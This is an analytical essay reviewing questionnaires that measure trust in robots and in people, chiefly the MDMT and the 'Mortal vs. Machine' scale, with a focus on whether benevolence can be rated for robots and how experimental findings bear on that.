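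*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) adapted 12 of the items for a small talking robot that helped people solve a mystery. One version of the robot offered encouragement and help when it detected frustration or hesitation. The other gave basic guidance and mostly waited for questions. Among the 24 people whose speech the robot could follow well enough, the first version scored 77 out of 100 for trust and the second scored 59. People's answers were not reliably more accurate with either version, so Heron and Lau attribute the higher trust to the quality of the interaction.

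But the more responsive robot also gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the other. People may have rated its performance higher because it was more useful, even if the extra help wasn't enough to solve the puzzle. The result also depends on leaving out five sessions in which speech recognition failed badly. With those sessions included, the estimated advantage fell from about 13 points to 7, and the data were compatible with no advantage.

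Heron and Lau also used a scale for industrial robots, with items such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". They describe the TPS-HRI as measuring a judgement of how well the robot performs, and the industrial scale as measuring something closer to a feeling that arises while people work with it. If a worker considers the forklift reliable but is still wary of it, the TPS-HRI would therefore mostly miss that wariness.

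### Four dimensions instead of two

Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle designed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) as a short questionnaire that people could answer about a human, a robot, an AI system or even an animal. Its items are single words and short phrases, so they need no rewording when the trustee changes. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, the MDMT measures perceived trustworthiness, because its items are about the trustee's qualities, not the respondent's willingness to be vulnerable.

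In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) explain that they expected trust to have two dimensions. Capacity trust, which research on automation had emphasised, meant trusting that an agent can complete a task. Personal trust, which psychologists had studied between people, meant trusting that the agent "will not place you at risk". They collected 62 words and phrases from the research literature and a thesaurus, including "skilled", "reliable" and "honest". Participants placed each one on a line between the two kinds of trust.

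Malle and Ullman then used principal components analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions that account for most of the variation in the ratings. It groups words whose ratings vary together across participants. For example, if people who placed "truthful" closer to personal trust also placed "genuine" closer to it, those words would tend to form a group. Ratings along a single line could therefore produce more than two groups. They were surprised to find four, which they called Capable, Reliable, Ethical and Sincere.

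In a second study, participants sorted 32 words related to trust and five unrelated words into five bins. Four bins represented types of person, each labelled with one of the four dimensions, and the fifth was for everything else. For the words that fitted each bin best, between 51% and 88% of people agreed on the placement, compared with the 20% expected from random sorting. But because the researchers had labelled the bins in advance, the study was better suited to confirming the four dimensions than to finding different ones.

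The first version of the questionnaire, which Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, made available to other researchers, has four items for each dimension:

- Reliable: "reliable", "predictable", "someone you can count on", "consistent"
- Capable: "capable", "skilled", "competent", "meticulous"
- Ethical: "ethical", "respectable", "principled", "has integrity"
- Sincere: "sincere", "genuine", "candid", "authentic"

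People rate each item from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very") or choose "Does Not Fit". The researcher averages the four items in each subscale, then combines Reliable and Capable into a capacity trust score, and Ethical and Sincere into a moral trust score. Cronbach's alpha is 0.92 for both capacity subscales, and 0.81 and 0.79 for the moral ones.

A worker can choose "Does Not Fit" instead of making up a rating for how sincere a forklift is. The researcher treats that answer as missing and averages her other ratings. Malle and Ullman report that people choose the option more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. A forklift's moral score therefore comes only from workers who think at least some of those items apply to it, and they may not be typical of the workforce.

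Although the first study defined personal trust in terms of risk, no item in the questionnaire mentions risk or injury. A forklift could be dangerous because it has poor brakes, which would lower its capacity score. It could also be dangerous because it puts speed ahead of safety. In that case, the worker might rate it as less ethical, but she could also rate it as highly principled because it always follows its priorities. The MDMT has no item on whether she shares those priorities.

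The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) entry lists this version as meeting 8 of the 13 criteria. The reviewers found a clear definition of trust and evidence about reliability, but no test of whether the scores relate to anything outside the questionnaire.

### Benevolence as a fifth group

Much research on trust between people includes benevolence, which the first MDMT did not measure separately. For his dissertation, Ullman therefore ran another sorting study with 41 terms, including some that described benevolence, such as "kind", "looks out for others" and "shows goodwill". This time, 92 participants sorted the terms into two to six groups without being given labels, then named the groups themselves.

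74% of participants made four, five or six groups, although making fewer would have been less work. The most common labels were "moral" (30 people), "competent" (29), "honest" (28), "dependable" (23) and "caring" (21). "Kind" and "benevolent" were also common. Several statistical methods, including cluster analysis, supported five groups based on how often participants put each pair of terms together.

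This is better evidence than the study with labelled bins, because participants could have put the kindness words with the ethical ones. But Ullman had deliberately added several words with similar meanings, so the grouping is not very surprising. The participants, like the people who rated words for Jian and colleagues, were not judging a particular robot or person.

The second version of the MDMT has 20 items, four for each of five subscales: Reliable, Competent, Ethical, Transparent and Benevolent. Competent was called Capable in the first version, and Transparent was called Sincere. There is also a ten-item short form for studies that measure trust repeatedly. The second version meets only 3 of the 13 criteria in the HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) entry, far fewer than its predecessor. This is mainly because the short 2023 paper does not list the final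 items and refers readers to Ullman's dissertation for many of the details.

A more serious problem, which Malle and Ullman point out themselves, is that correlations between the subscales are often above 0.50 when people rate an actual agent, and principal components analysis typically finds only two factors, performance and moral. They suggest that people's concept of trust may be more detailed than their judgments of a particular robot or human. For example, a worker may know the difference between honesty and kindness but have seen too little of the forklift, or of a new driver, to give the two qualities different ratings.

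They also argue that this kind of analysis may be the wrong test, because it groups together anything that is correlated. Height and weight are correlated, but a doctor needs both. A better test is whether new information about one quality changes the matching subscale most. In an experiment in Ullman's dissertation, information about kindness changed the benevolence subscale most. Researchers without such evidence for their own robot should be cautious about interpreting five separate scores.

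The two factors do not give the warehouse manager both of the scores in the MvM model. Performance corresponds fairly well to MvM's ability, but the moral factor does not correspond to value congruence, since an honest and kind driver can have different priorities from the worker's.

### The MDMT in recent studies

Malle and Ullman encourage researchers to choose the subscales that suit their robot, and many do. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) studied a robot's failures with four performance items ("reliable", "consistent", "competent" and "skilled"). *Intent-Handover* (2025), which tested a robot that hands objects to people, used competence, reliability and benevolence. Both measured trust using the MDMT, but only the second included benevolence, so only it could have detected that people thought a robot was acting against their interests.

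Some researchers also add questions about physical harm. *Intent-Handover* separately measured how safe people felt about contact between their hand and the robot's gripper. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), one robot appeared to have two identities, and participants rated how wary they were of each and how likely it was to cause harm, which the MDMT does not measure.

Combining subscales can hide differences between them. In *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025), patients had sessions with a robot exercise instructor, with and without a brain interface. They rated its transparency at 5.8 with the interface and 5.23 without it. But the moral score, which combines transparency with ethics and benevolence, was 4.98 with the interface and 4.88 without it. The performance scores were higher than the moral scores, at 5.63 with the interface and 5.85 without it. One patient explained,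 "I trust a robot more than a human; they are more predictable".

The five subscales can also fail to reflect a change in the robot's behaviour. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online videos of Furhat, a talking robot with an animated face, as a family's healthcare assistant. The robot said it was 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembered the time as 5 pm. Each participant saw one of four versions, in which the robot either backed up its answer with explanations and records or simply repeated it, and was either sociable or businesslike. The sociable robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured.

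None of the five MDMT subscales differed significantly between the four versions. The p-values ranged from 0.508 for benevolence to 0.960 for competence, all above the usual 0.05 threshold. Testing transparency or sociability separately would not have changed this, because the overall differences were too small. The subscales were internally consistent, with alphas between 0.91 and 0.95, but a consistent scale can still be insensitive to the behaviour a researcher is studying.

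Participants had noticed the robot's explanations. When it gave none, 50% thought the conflict was most likely due to a mistake by the user, and 5% thought somebody else had changed the robot's information. When it explained itself, these figures were 22% and 35%. Oddly, people did not rate the robot with explanations as more transparent. One possible reason is that the MDMT's Transparent subscale is largely about honesty, and a robot can leave an appointment unexplained without lying about it. In Ullman's sorting study, people's own names for the Transparent group were "honest", "authentic" and "candid".

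The sociable robot's benevolence score is harder to explain this way, since empathy is supposed to make a robot seem caring. People may have seen its friendly manner as programming, or a short video may not have given them enough information to judge. With only 43 to 45 people per version, the study could also have missed modest differences.

Of the 166 participants who chose one of the two times, 68% said they would follow the robot's recommendation. Those who chose the robot's time rated its performance at 4.68 on average and its moral qualities at 3.87, compared with 4.25 and 3.52 among people who went with the user's memory, but these differences were not significant. Of the 35 people who blamed the robot for the conflict, 16 would still have taken the medication at 4 pm. Wang and colleagues call this overtrust, but it is more precisely a stated intention to rely on the robot, and some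 people may have thought that taking a pill an hour early was harmless.

Striking behavior can raise a robot's score on one dimension and lower it on others. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025), 90 people took a toy ice cream cone from a robot arm. In one round the robot simply handed over the cone. In the other it first teased them like a Turkish street vendor, swinging or twisting the cone away whenever they reached for it. People rated the teasing robot as more competent but trusted it less and felt less safe. Each participant met the robot in person and rated both versions, which makes differences easier to detect than when separate groups each watch one video.

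## Whether a robot can be rated on benevolence

Malle and Ullman added benevolence to the second version of their questionnaire. *Mortal vs. Machine* leaves it out, and its argument for doing so consists of four claims:

1. Robots have no goodwill, so they cannot be benevolent.
2. People who have to rate a robot's benevolence often find that the items don't apply.
3. When a robot does seem benevolent, people are really judging the humans behind it, such as its designers or the organisation that uses it.
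4. A shorter scale loses little, because ability and value congruence are the beliefs that best predict reliance on robots.

These claims are about robots, but removing benevolence items also affects how trust in people is measured. A bi-referent scale uses the same items for both, so a researcher who stops asking whether a robotic forklift cares about the worker also stops asking whether a human driver does.

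### Having goodwill and seeming to have it

*Mortal vs. Machine* calls items such as "My advisor is concerned for my welfare" "forced metaphors" when the advisor is a robot arm that stacks pallets. But even if the arm isn't concerned for anyone, a worker may believe that it is, and a questionnaire measures her belief. People trust con artists who seem kind, and a researcher explaining that trust would have to ask the victims how kind the con artist seemed. Beliefs about ability can also be wrong, as when a worker rates a forklift's brakes highly just before they fail, but researchers wouldn't drop the ability items for that reason.

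Managers have reason to find out whether workers believe a robot has goodwill towards them, and more reason if that belief is false. Mistaken beliefs still affect what people do. A worker who thinks a robotic forklift is looking out for her may step into its path and expect it to stop.

The paper accepts that polite phrases, eye contact and expressions of empathy make robots seem warmer and make people more likely to comply with them. It suggests that researchers could return to rating robots on benevolence if robots ever attain "authentic moral agency" or if measurement improves. But if what matters is people's beliefs about robots, researchers should return to it as soon as people start to see robots as caring, which could happen long before robots are capable of it.

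Philosophers also ask whether trusting something requires believing in its goodwill. In 1986, Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react when things go wrong. "Trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed," she wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. An older edition of the encyclopedia gives the example of an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but can't betray her. In *Trust*, a later series of lectures, Baier treats belief in the other's goodwill and competence as one part of trust. Another part is a feeling that people notice mostly when they lose it, for example when they move from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one.

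On Baier's account, a worker who thinks a robotic forklift has no goodwill can rely on it but cannot trust it. This implies that a trust scale without benevolence would measure people's grounds for relying on a robot, and would miss part of what makes a worker trust a human driver.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes that it is still an open question whether trust requires a belief in goodwill. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can also trust something by no longer questioning whether it will do its job. A climber trusts her rope in this way when she stops thinking about whether it will hold, as a worker would trust the forklift once she stopped looking over her shoulder at it. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a more basic kind of trust, which people place in objects, their surroundings and their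 own senses before they can form justified beliefs.

Nguyen's account suits MvM better than Baier's, because it allows people to trust a robot without considering its motives. But Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as an additional form of trust, so a worker may still trust her human colleague partly because she thinks he means well. Coliva's hinge trust comes before beliefs about the trustee, so a questionnaire about such beliefs could not measure it, whether or not it included items on benevolence.

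Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, finds some prominent arguments against speaking of trust in non-agents inconclusive, and points out that reserving the word for agents has a drawback, because it would also restrict people's ability to distrust non-agents. Under that restriction, a worker who said she distrusted a forklift would be misusing the word, even if she had good reason to keep away from it.

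### How people rate a robot on words that may not fit

People may be unable to answer questionnaire items about a robot's benevolence, even if their beliefs about it are worth measuring. *Mortal vs. Machine* relies mainly on two experiments for this claim. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) let people say when an item made no sense for a robot, then looked at how often and why they did so.

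In the first experiment, 78 Americans watched a video that told a story in text, with a picture of a robot that did not look human. They had to imagine asking the robot for directions to a meeting room. On the way, it entered an unrelated room and spun in two circles. After the meeting, a fire alarm went off and the robot beckoned them to follow it away from a glowing exit sign.

Each person then answered one of four sets of items:

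- a ten-item scale on willingness to rely on the robot, which included four items adapted from Mayer and Davis
- the 14-item short form of Schaefer's TPS-HRI
- ten items on being capable and reliable, from an early version of the MDMT
- ten items on being sincere and ethical, from the same version

Besides the usual ratings, people could choose "Non-applicable to this robot" or "Non-applicable to robots in general".

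The 21 people who rated the sincere and ethical items marked 34.3% of them, on average, as inapplicable to robots in general. For the capable and reliable items, the average was 6.7%, and nobody marked any item on the other two scales this way. Raters most often marked "principled" as inapplicable (46.6%), followed by "truthful" and "benevolent" (42.8% each). With 21 raters, 42.8% is nine people. No whole number of people gives 46.6%, but ten would be 47.6%, so probably only one more person marked "principled" than "benevolent".

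People seemed to disagree widely about whether a robot can be benevolent. The standard deviation for the sincere and ethical items was 32.6 percentage points, almost as large as the average, which suggests that some people marked most of the items and others marked few or none.

Some ordinary items about performance and communication didn't fit this robot either. On the TPS-HRI, 37.5% of raters said "provide appropriate information" did not apply to it, and 31.2% said the same about "communicate with people". On average, raters marked 14.7% of the scale's items as inapplicable, although Schaefer wrote the scale specifically for robots.

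Chita-Tegmark and colleagues also asked people to explain their answers. They grouped the explanations for the sincere and ethical items as follows.

| Explanation | Example or detail | Typical rating, if people gave one |
|---|---|---|
| The word only describes humans | A robot cannot have a human trait | Neutral or low |
| The word means something different for robots | "Even if they say something that is dishonest, it is honest to them" | Moderately high |
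| Robots lack something that the word requires | They have no feelings | Low |
| Robots lack something that would rule the word out | They cannot lie or have ill intent | High |
| The opposite makes no sense | "I don't see how the robot can be disingenuous" | Often very high |
| The robot follows its programming | It can only show benevolence if someone programs it to | Mostly high |
| The robot reflects its programmer | "Robots are only as good as their creator" | Varied |
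| The robot did its task badly | It went to the wrong room first | Low |
| The story gives too little information | Nobody could know from one video | Neutral |

This is better evidence for MvM than the percentages. Two workers who agree that the forklift has no intentions could rate its benevolence at 1 and 7. Their average would be 4, the same as if both thought it was moderately kind. A third worker may rate it 2 because it keeps dropping pallets, which is a complaint about its ability.

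The second experiment tested whether these reactions depend on the robot. Its 126 participants each answered all four sets of items, in random order. Some read the same evacuation story, and others read about a talking humanoid robot that played a computer game against them. The robot promised not to use a power that freezes the opponent's spaceship, used it anyway, then apologised and said it had pressed the wrong button.

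People who read the evacuation story marked 19.4% of the sincere and ethical items as inapplicable to robots in general, and another 12.5% as "non-applicable to this robot". People who read about the game marked 4.0% and 1.7%. If people had a fixed idea of what robots can be, the figures for robots in general should not have depended on which robot they had just read about. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that people's mental models of robots are fragile and that people readily treat a robot as human-like in a social situation.

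The two stories differ in too many ways to show why. The game robot looks human, talks, and breaks a promise, and any of these could make "honest" seem more applicable. The method also seems to affect the answers. The same evacuation story produced 34.3% in the first experiment but 19.4% in the second, where people didn't have to explain their ratings and saw the social items mixed in with performance items.

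Half of the participants in the second experiment were not given the options for marking an item as inapplicable, so they had to rate every item. This hardly changed the average scores. On the sincere and ethical items, the evacuation robot scored 4.03 out of 7 both with and without the options, while the game robot scored 3.20 with them and 3.43 without. No difference on any scale was statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but there was clearly no large one.

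The average rating can stay the same even when the meaning of the answers changes. If one person rates a robot as "principled" because it follows its program and another rates it as unprincipled because it has no morals, their ratings can cancel out. People were also more likely to choose "neither disagree nor agree" for items that others had often marked as inapplicable, so that answer might mean moderate trust or "I can't rate this". On the TPS-HRI, they were more likely to answer 0% for such items. If a worker gives the silent forklift 0% for "communicate with people", its trust score falls even though nobody expects a forklift to do that.

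### What MvM concludes from these experiments

In two experiments by Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, people could flag survey items as inapplicable to robots. On average, they flagged about a third of the sincere and ethical items in the first experiment and a fifth or less in the second. Nearly half of the raters flagged certain items, but only in the first experiment. *Mortal vs. Machine* incorrectly reports that people flagged "nearly half of all benevolence-type survey items" across the two experiments.

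"Benevolent" was also the only one of those ten items that clearly described benevolence. The others were "honest", "principled", "reputable", "respectable", "scrupulous", "sincere", "genuine", "truthful" and "authentic". Most of these are much closer to integrity, as Mayer and colleagues define it. *Mortal vs. Machine* gives "This robot is principled" as its example of a benevolence-type item, although adhering to principles is the core of integrity.

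So if these results are a reason to drop benevolence, they are just as much a reason to drop integrity. MvM keeps part of integrity by renaming it "value congruence", removing most of the moral language, and asking about priorities and trade-offs instead. That is sensible, but researchers could reword benevolence too. For example, they could replace "The robot cares about me" with "The robot avoids harming me, even if this slows down its work". A worker can answer that about either forklift driver without deciding whether a machine has feelings.

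The reworded item would overlap with value congruence, because protecting the worker is also a priority, but a worker could still hold one belief without the other. Suppose she thinks that an urgent delivery justifies a small risk to herself, but the robot always slows down for her. She could believe that it protects her interests but does not share her priorities. *Mortal vs. Machine* has a similar example about people, in which a student feels that her parents love her but don't value the same things in a career as she does.

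The paper also says that benevolence items cause "high dropout". This seems to mean that people mark the items as not applicable, since the paper later refers to "'not applicable' dropout". In survey research, dropout normally means that people stop answering the questionnaire or leave the study. Of the 82 people who started the first experiment, 78 completed it, and nothing suggests that the other four left because of the word "benevolent".

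Elsewhere, the paper cites the experiments as showing that people cannot answer benevolence items about robots, but most raters either rated the evacuation robot on "benevolent" or said that the word did not suit this particular robot, rather than robots in general. In the second experiment, at least some people rated every item even when they could opt out. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues themselves recommend keeping such items, because researchers who removed every word that seems too human for one robot would miss people's tendency to trust other robots socially. They propose scales that run from one word to its opposite, such as "dishonest" to "honest", with separate options for "n/a to this robot", "n/a to robots in general" and "not enough information".

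Their advice doesn't fully solve the problem when a person is being compared with a robot. The forklift is more like the evacuation robot than the talking humanoid, so many workers might opt out of rating its benevolence, while nearly all of them would probably rate the human driver's. The manager would then be comparing nearly everyone's opinion of the driver with a minority's opinion of the robot, and that minority might be unusual. She could compare only the ratings of workers who rated both, but in a small warehouse that might leave very few people.

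This is a better reason to leave benevolence out of the main comparison than to drop it from the questionnaire. Researchers need the item to find out how many workers say that a robot cannot be benevolent, which is useful information in itself.

### Judging the people behind the robot

*Mortal vs. Machine* calls a robot's apparent benevolence a "second-order construct". According to the paper, friendly behaviour affects people because of what they infer about the robot's designers, its regulators and the leaders of the organisation that uses it. If a robotic forklift stops to let a worker pass, she may conclude that someone at the company wants her to be safe.

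The paper cites *The Social Triad Model* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2023) on the complexity of such judgements. *The Social Triad Model* argues that research on trust in robots has neglected a third party besides the user and the robot: the deployer, or whoever the user considers responsible for the robot. The deployer may be the employer, even if others own the robot and programmed it. The model draws on work by Clark and Fischer, who compare social robots to ventriloquists' dummies. People can respond to the dummy as a character while knowing that a performer controls it.

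The model came partly from the researchers' attempts to run the same experiment in three places. Participants had to guide a robot arm over a set of narrow tubes so it could pull out bolts with a magnetic tool. At a university, staff and students volunteered with few worries, because the task was unrelated to their own work and doing it badly could not hurt them.

At a manufacturing firm without a union, workers feared that the company would use poor results to choose whom to make redundant. The researchers ran workshops with them, said they were independent of the firm and promised to give it only combined results. The workers' attitudes improved and the experiment went ahead, although neither the robot nor the task had changed.

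The experiment at an aerospace firm never took place. The workforce was already in a dispute with management over automation. Workers dismissed the researchers' assurances that they were independent, and management ruled out workshops like those at the other firm.

In a separate focus group, 11 people built Lego models of robots that provide care. Several imagined a robot as a good confidant because it would not judge them. When the researchers asked them to reverse the tone of their stories, one participant worried that a manager could exploit what employees had told the robot. Even if the robot seemed discreet, people could trust it with a secret only as far as they trusted whoever had access to its data.

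These cases make it plausible that distrust of an employer can extend to its robot. But they are about people's willingness to take part in research and their ideas about imaginary robots, and the three workplaces differed in much more than trust in management. As Cameron and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has formally tested the model. They suggest experiments that vary who deploys a robot, or whether the deployer wants it to increase safety or output. They also predict that a robot's friendly behaviour, such as apologising, could backfire with users who distrust the deployer, because those users might see it as manipulation.

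MvM makes a stronger claim than the Social Triad Model because it requires judgements about the people behind the robot to explain the effects of apparent benevolence, not just add to them. To test this, researchers would have to measure beliefs about the robot and the deployer separately and check whether the robot's manner still matters after controlling for beliefs about the deployer. For now, the best evidence is how people explain their ratings. Some participants in the evacuation experiment mentioned the robot's programmer, but others mentioned its lack of emotions, inability to lie or detour into the wrong room.

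The argument also applies to value congruence. A forklift puts speed first because somebody wrote its software or chose its settings, so a worker who objects to its priorities could equally be judging those people. *Mortal vs. Machine* replies, in effect, that robots do have "operational values", such as the penalties that their software tries to minimise. This makes value congruence different from benevolence, because an engineer can look up how heavily the forklift's software penalises delays, but the software has no comparable setting for benevolence.

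Still, if apparent benevolence does reflect opinions of management, a manager has a strong reason to measure it. Suppose workers believe that the warehouse bought a robotic forklift to replace them. MvM has no item for this belief, so they may express their resentment by disagreeing that the robot's decisions "reflect priorities similar to mine". The manager sees a low value congruence score and has an engineer adjust the robot's speed. The workers still dislike the robot because they still think it was bought to replace them.

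The paper suggests using its ten-item scale over time to find out whether "corporate outreach elevates benevolence perceptions" enough to make up for occasional failures, but none of the items could show this.

A better solution is to ask about the people directly. Moritz Körber's 2018 questionnaire on trust in automation includes two items on whether the developers are trustworthy and whether they take the user's well-being seriously. Cameron and colleagues quote Körber's view that it is "hard to imagine" developers who did not act benevolently, but workers at the two factories could easily imagine their employers not acting benevolently.

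Developers may also be the wrong people to ask about, since most workers will never meet them. Cameron and colleagues suggest adapting questionnaires about employees' trust in their managers. The benevolence items that Mayer and Davis used at the plastics firm would not need adapting, because they are already about management, as in "Top management is very concerned about my welfare."

### What a scale without benevolence could miss

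*Mortal vs. Machine* describes ability and value congruence as the two beliefs "most predictive of robot reliance". It presents no new data, and states that nobody has fully tested the ten items against outside criteria such as behaviour. Evidence of what a scale loses by omitting benevolence has to come from experiments that varied how well-meaning a robot seemed.

In *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman (2021) gave people new information about a robot or a human and measured how their ratings changed. Information about kindness changed benevolence ratings more than it changed any other ratings, and it changed benevolence ratings more than other information did, such as information about reliability or sincerity.

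Ullman would not have found this pattern if people had treated benevolence as meaningless for robots, or as just another word for "good". But the experiment does not show that benevolence matters for trust. People who have just read that an agent is kind may rate it as kinder because the words match. The published paper on this version of the MDMT reports no test of validity, according to the HRI Scale Database.

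A robot's manner does not always affect its ratings on the benevolence subscale. In Wang and colleagues' videos of a healthcare robot, a sociable manner made no significant difference to these ratings. But researchers in Delft found that ratings of a robot's benevolence rose over time, which fits Mayer and colleagues' view that evidence of benevolence takes time to gather.

Two experiments varied a robot's stated intentions. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and colleagues showed 320 people a video of a robot guarding an entrance. It checked visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal weapon on one of three visitors. The researchers varied how reliable the robot was and which of four intentions people were told it had. Its reliability affected both how trustworthy people considered it and how willing they were to be vulnerable to it. Its stated intention affected how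 trustworthy they considered it, but the researchers report no such effect on their willingness to be vulnerable.

In a follow-up with 340 people, Lyons, Jessup and Vo compared a security robot with benevolent intentions to one that aimed to protect itself (*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, 2022). This time, people trusted the benevolent robot more. The results suggest that intentions may matter most when the robot has discretion over how to carry them out. If this holds for other robots, we would expect workers to care more about the intentions of a forklift that chooses its own route and decides when to brake than about those of one that follows a painted line.

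These results don't clearly favour either side. They show that people use information about a robot's intentions, which they would have little reason to do if only its performance mattered. But whether a robot protects people or itself is also a question of priorities. A worker who wants human safety to come first could give the self-protective robot a low score for value congruence, and that score would reveal the problem without any mention of benevolence in MvM.

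In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) varied a robot's warmth, which they describe as good intentions towards another. They showed 157 people videos of a shell game, in which one player hid an object under one of three shells and another guessed where it was. Pepper, a humanoid robot, stood next to the guesser and seemed to know the answer. The warm robot sympathised when the guesser lost, gave correct advice and cheered each win. The cold robot belittled the guesser, gave misleading advice and was gleeful when it worked. In the last round, the guesser ignored the cold robot's advice and won, and the robot sulked.

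Viewers rated the warm robot's trustworthiness at 3.37 on a five-point scale and the cold robot's at 2.22. Their anticipated trust, meaning faith in the robot's solution when they are unsure, was 3.40 for the warm robot and 2.90 for the cold one on a seven-point scale. The robot's behaviour explained about 29% of the variation in trustworthiness but only 3% of the variation in anticipated trust.

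An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 155 people, varied competence instead of warmth. This time the robot did the guessing, and was right in either three out of four rounds or one out of four. The more competent robot scored higher for both anticipated trust (3.03 compared with 2.10) and trustworthiness (3.23 compared with 2.70). Competence had a larger effect than warmth on anticipated trust, but a smaller effect on trustworthiness. The size of each effect depends on how strongly the researchers varied the robot's behaviour, so the comparison does not show which quality matters more in general.

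The choice of measures probably explains part of the pattern. The trustworthiness items were "trustworthy", "good", "truthful", "unbiased" and "honest", words that hardly anyone would choose for a robot that had just cheated a player. Anticipated trust is about whether the robot will find the best solution, so it depends more on competence. Omitting benevolence may therefore matter less for a scale meant to predict whether people will hand over a task than for one meant to measure whether they see a robot as trustworthy.

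The effect of warmth did not differ significantly between versions in which the robot had a name, a voice and gestures and versions without them, in which it displayed its advice on a tablet. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can see good or bad intentions only in a robot that behaves like a person. But all versions used the same humanoid body, so the experiment is weak evidence about robots without one, such as a forklift. The viewers also never met the robot and were judging how it treated somebody else, whereas benevolence, in Mayer and colleagues' sense, is about how the trustee feels towards the trustor.

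It is unclear which MvM score the cold robot would affect. It knew the right answer, so it did not lack ability in the usual sense. It was trying to make the player lose, but *Mortal vs. Machine* distinguishes value congruence from goal alignment, which concerns the outcome an agent aims for. By that definition, a robot that competently works against its user has neither a performance deficit nor, strictly speaking, a clash of priorities. Many people would probably still give it a low score for value congruence, but a manager who read that score as a disagreement about trade-offs would misunderstand the complaint.

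Benevolence may also matter for feelings that ratings of performance don't capture. *Understanding affective trust in AI*, a dissertation on how comfortable people feel with AI applications, found that perceived benevolence was related to comfort in 21 of 24 tests, after accounting for familiarity and for cognitive trust, the more reasoned kind. Most of these tests used a single question for each belief, and the applications were not robots. The link could also run in either direction, since people who feel comfortable with an application may rate it as more benevolent. Still, the finding gives some reason to think that benevolence adds something beyond ratings of how well a machine works.

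Leaving out benevolence most clearly loses information about trust in human teammates. At the plastics firm, benevolence was more strongly linked to trust than ability was. Suppose a worker rates the human and robot forklift drivers equally on ability and value congruence but would only turn her back to the human. She may trust him more because he has looked out for her for years. MvM would not capture that difference in benevolence.

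*Mortal vs. Machine* acknowledges sacrificing some breadth to make the questionnaire quicker, and lets researchers add benevolence items when they need them. But researchers would have to know in advance that benevolence matters, and they often use a questionnaire to find out what matters. Adding benevolence would also lengthen MvM only from ten items to twelve, since Malle and Ullman report that two items per subscale work well in their short form. The manager could give both items a "does not apply" option, report them separately from the two main scores, and ask the same workers whether they think management has their welfare in mind.

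## Ability, and how mistakes change trust in robots and in people

The MvM model leaves out benevolence and rests on two beliefs, of which ability is the easier for people to judge in a robot. But according to *Mortal vs. Machine*, trust based on a robot's ability is also more fragile, and when a machine makes a mistake, trust "plummets faster and further than it would for a human". If that is right, a manager who hands out the questionnaire after a bad week will find a wider gap in trust between the robot and the human driver than after a good week, even if both dropped the same number of pallets. Experiments comparing human and robot partners have had conflicting results.

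### Competence and reliability

Ability combines competence (how well a trustee does the task at its best) with reliability (how often it does the task that well). For example, one robotic forklift may place a pallet on the highest shelf to within a centimetre but stall twice a shift, while another never stalls but can't reach that shelf. A technician may be able to fix the stalling, but a repair wouldn't extend the second forklift's reach.

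MvM combines competence and reliability in one ability score. Four of its five ability items, adapted from Mayer and Davis, cover capability, confidence in the trustee's abilities, knowledge of the work and a record of success. *Mortal vs. Machine* adds the fifth, "The [human/robot] is reliable", because the older scale does not measure reliability separately. Suppose a worker rates the forklift 7, the maximum, on every item and then, after a week of stalls, lowers only her reliability rating, to 3. Her ability score falls from 7 to 6.2, which still looks excellent. The manager could look at the fifth item by itself, though a single answer is a noisy measure.

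The paper also describes ability as a judgement about whether the trustee "can do the job better than I can", but none of the items includes that comparison. A worker who is an excellent driver may agree that the robot is very capable and still see no reason to let it take over.

People's trust in a robot can depend on whether its failures are all of the same kind, as well as on how often it fails. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a robot that failed during three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or carried on as if it were holding a piece it had failed to grip. Some participants saw the same failure three times, while others saw each kind once. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the failure was always the same. Participants also rated the robot higher if it acknowledged that something had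 gone wrong.

The researchers had expected people to adapt more easily to repeated failures of one kind, partly because of an earlier study of logistics professionals. Those professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions. Similarly, a worker might put up with a forklift that always stalls at the same corner, but not one that stalls just as often in unpredictable places.

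### Ability at one task and at others

Like Mayer and colleagues, *Mortal vs. Machine* treats ability as specific to a task. Its examples include commuters who relax in automated metros but are nervous about driverless taxis. It adds that observers "generalize a wider halo of competence around humans", while they think of a robot as good only at the job it was designed for. A worker who sees a new driver handle a forklift well may assume that he could also check a delivery note or train an apprentice, but she would probably not assume this about a robot doing the same job.

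The claim is plausible, but the paper cites no evidence for it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study in which either a robot or a human advised people on ethical military decisions, provides some indirect support. Some participants accepted that the robot had good information but did not trust its moral reasoning. One called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". But moral advice is an unusual case, because people may doubt that a machine has any morals, however competent they think it is in general. A better test would show people a robot and a person doing one task equally well, then ask how well each would do several other tasks.

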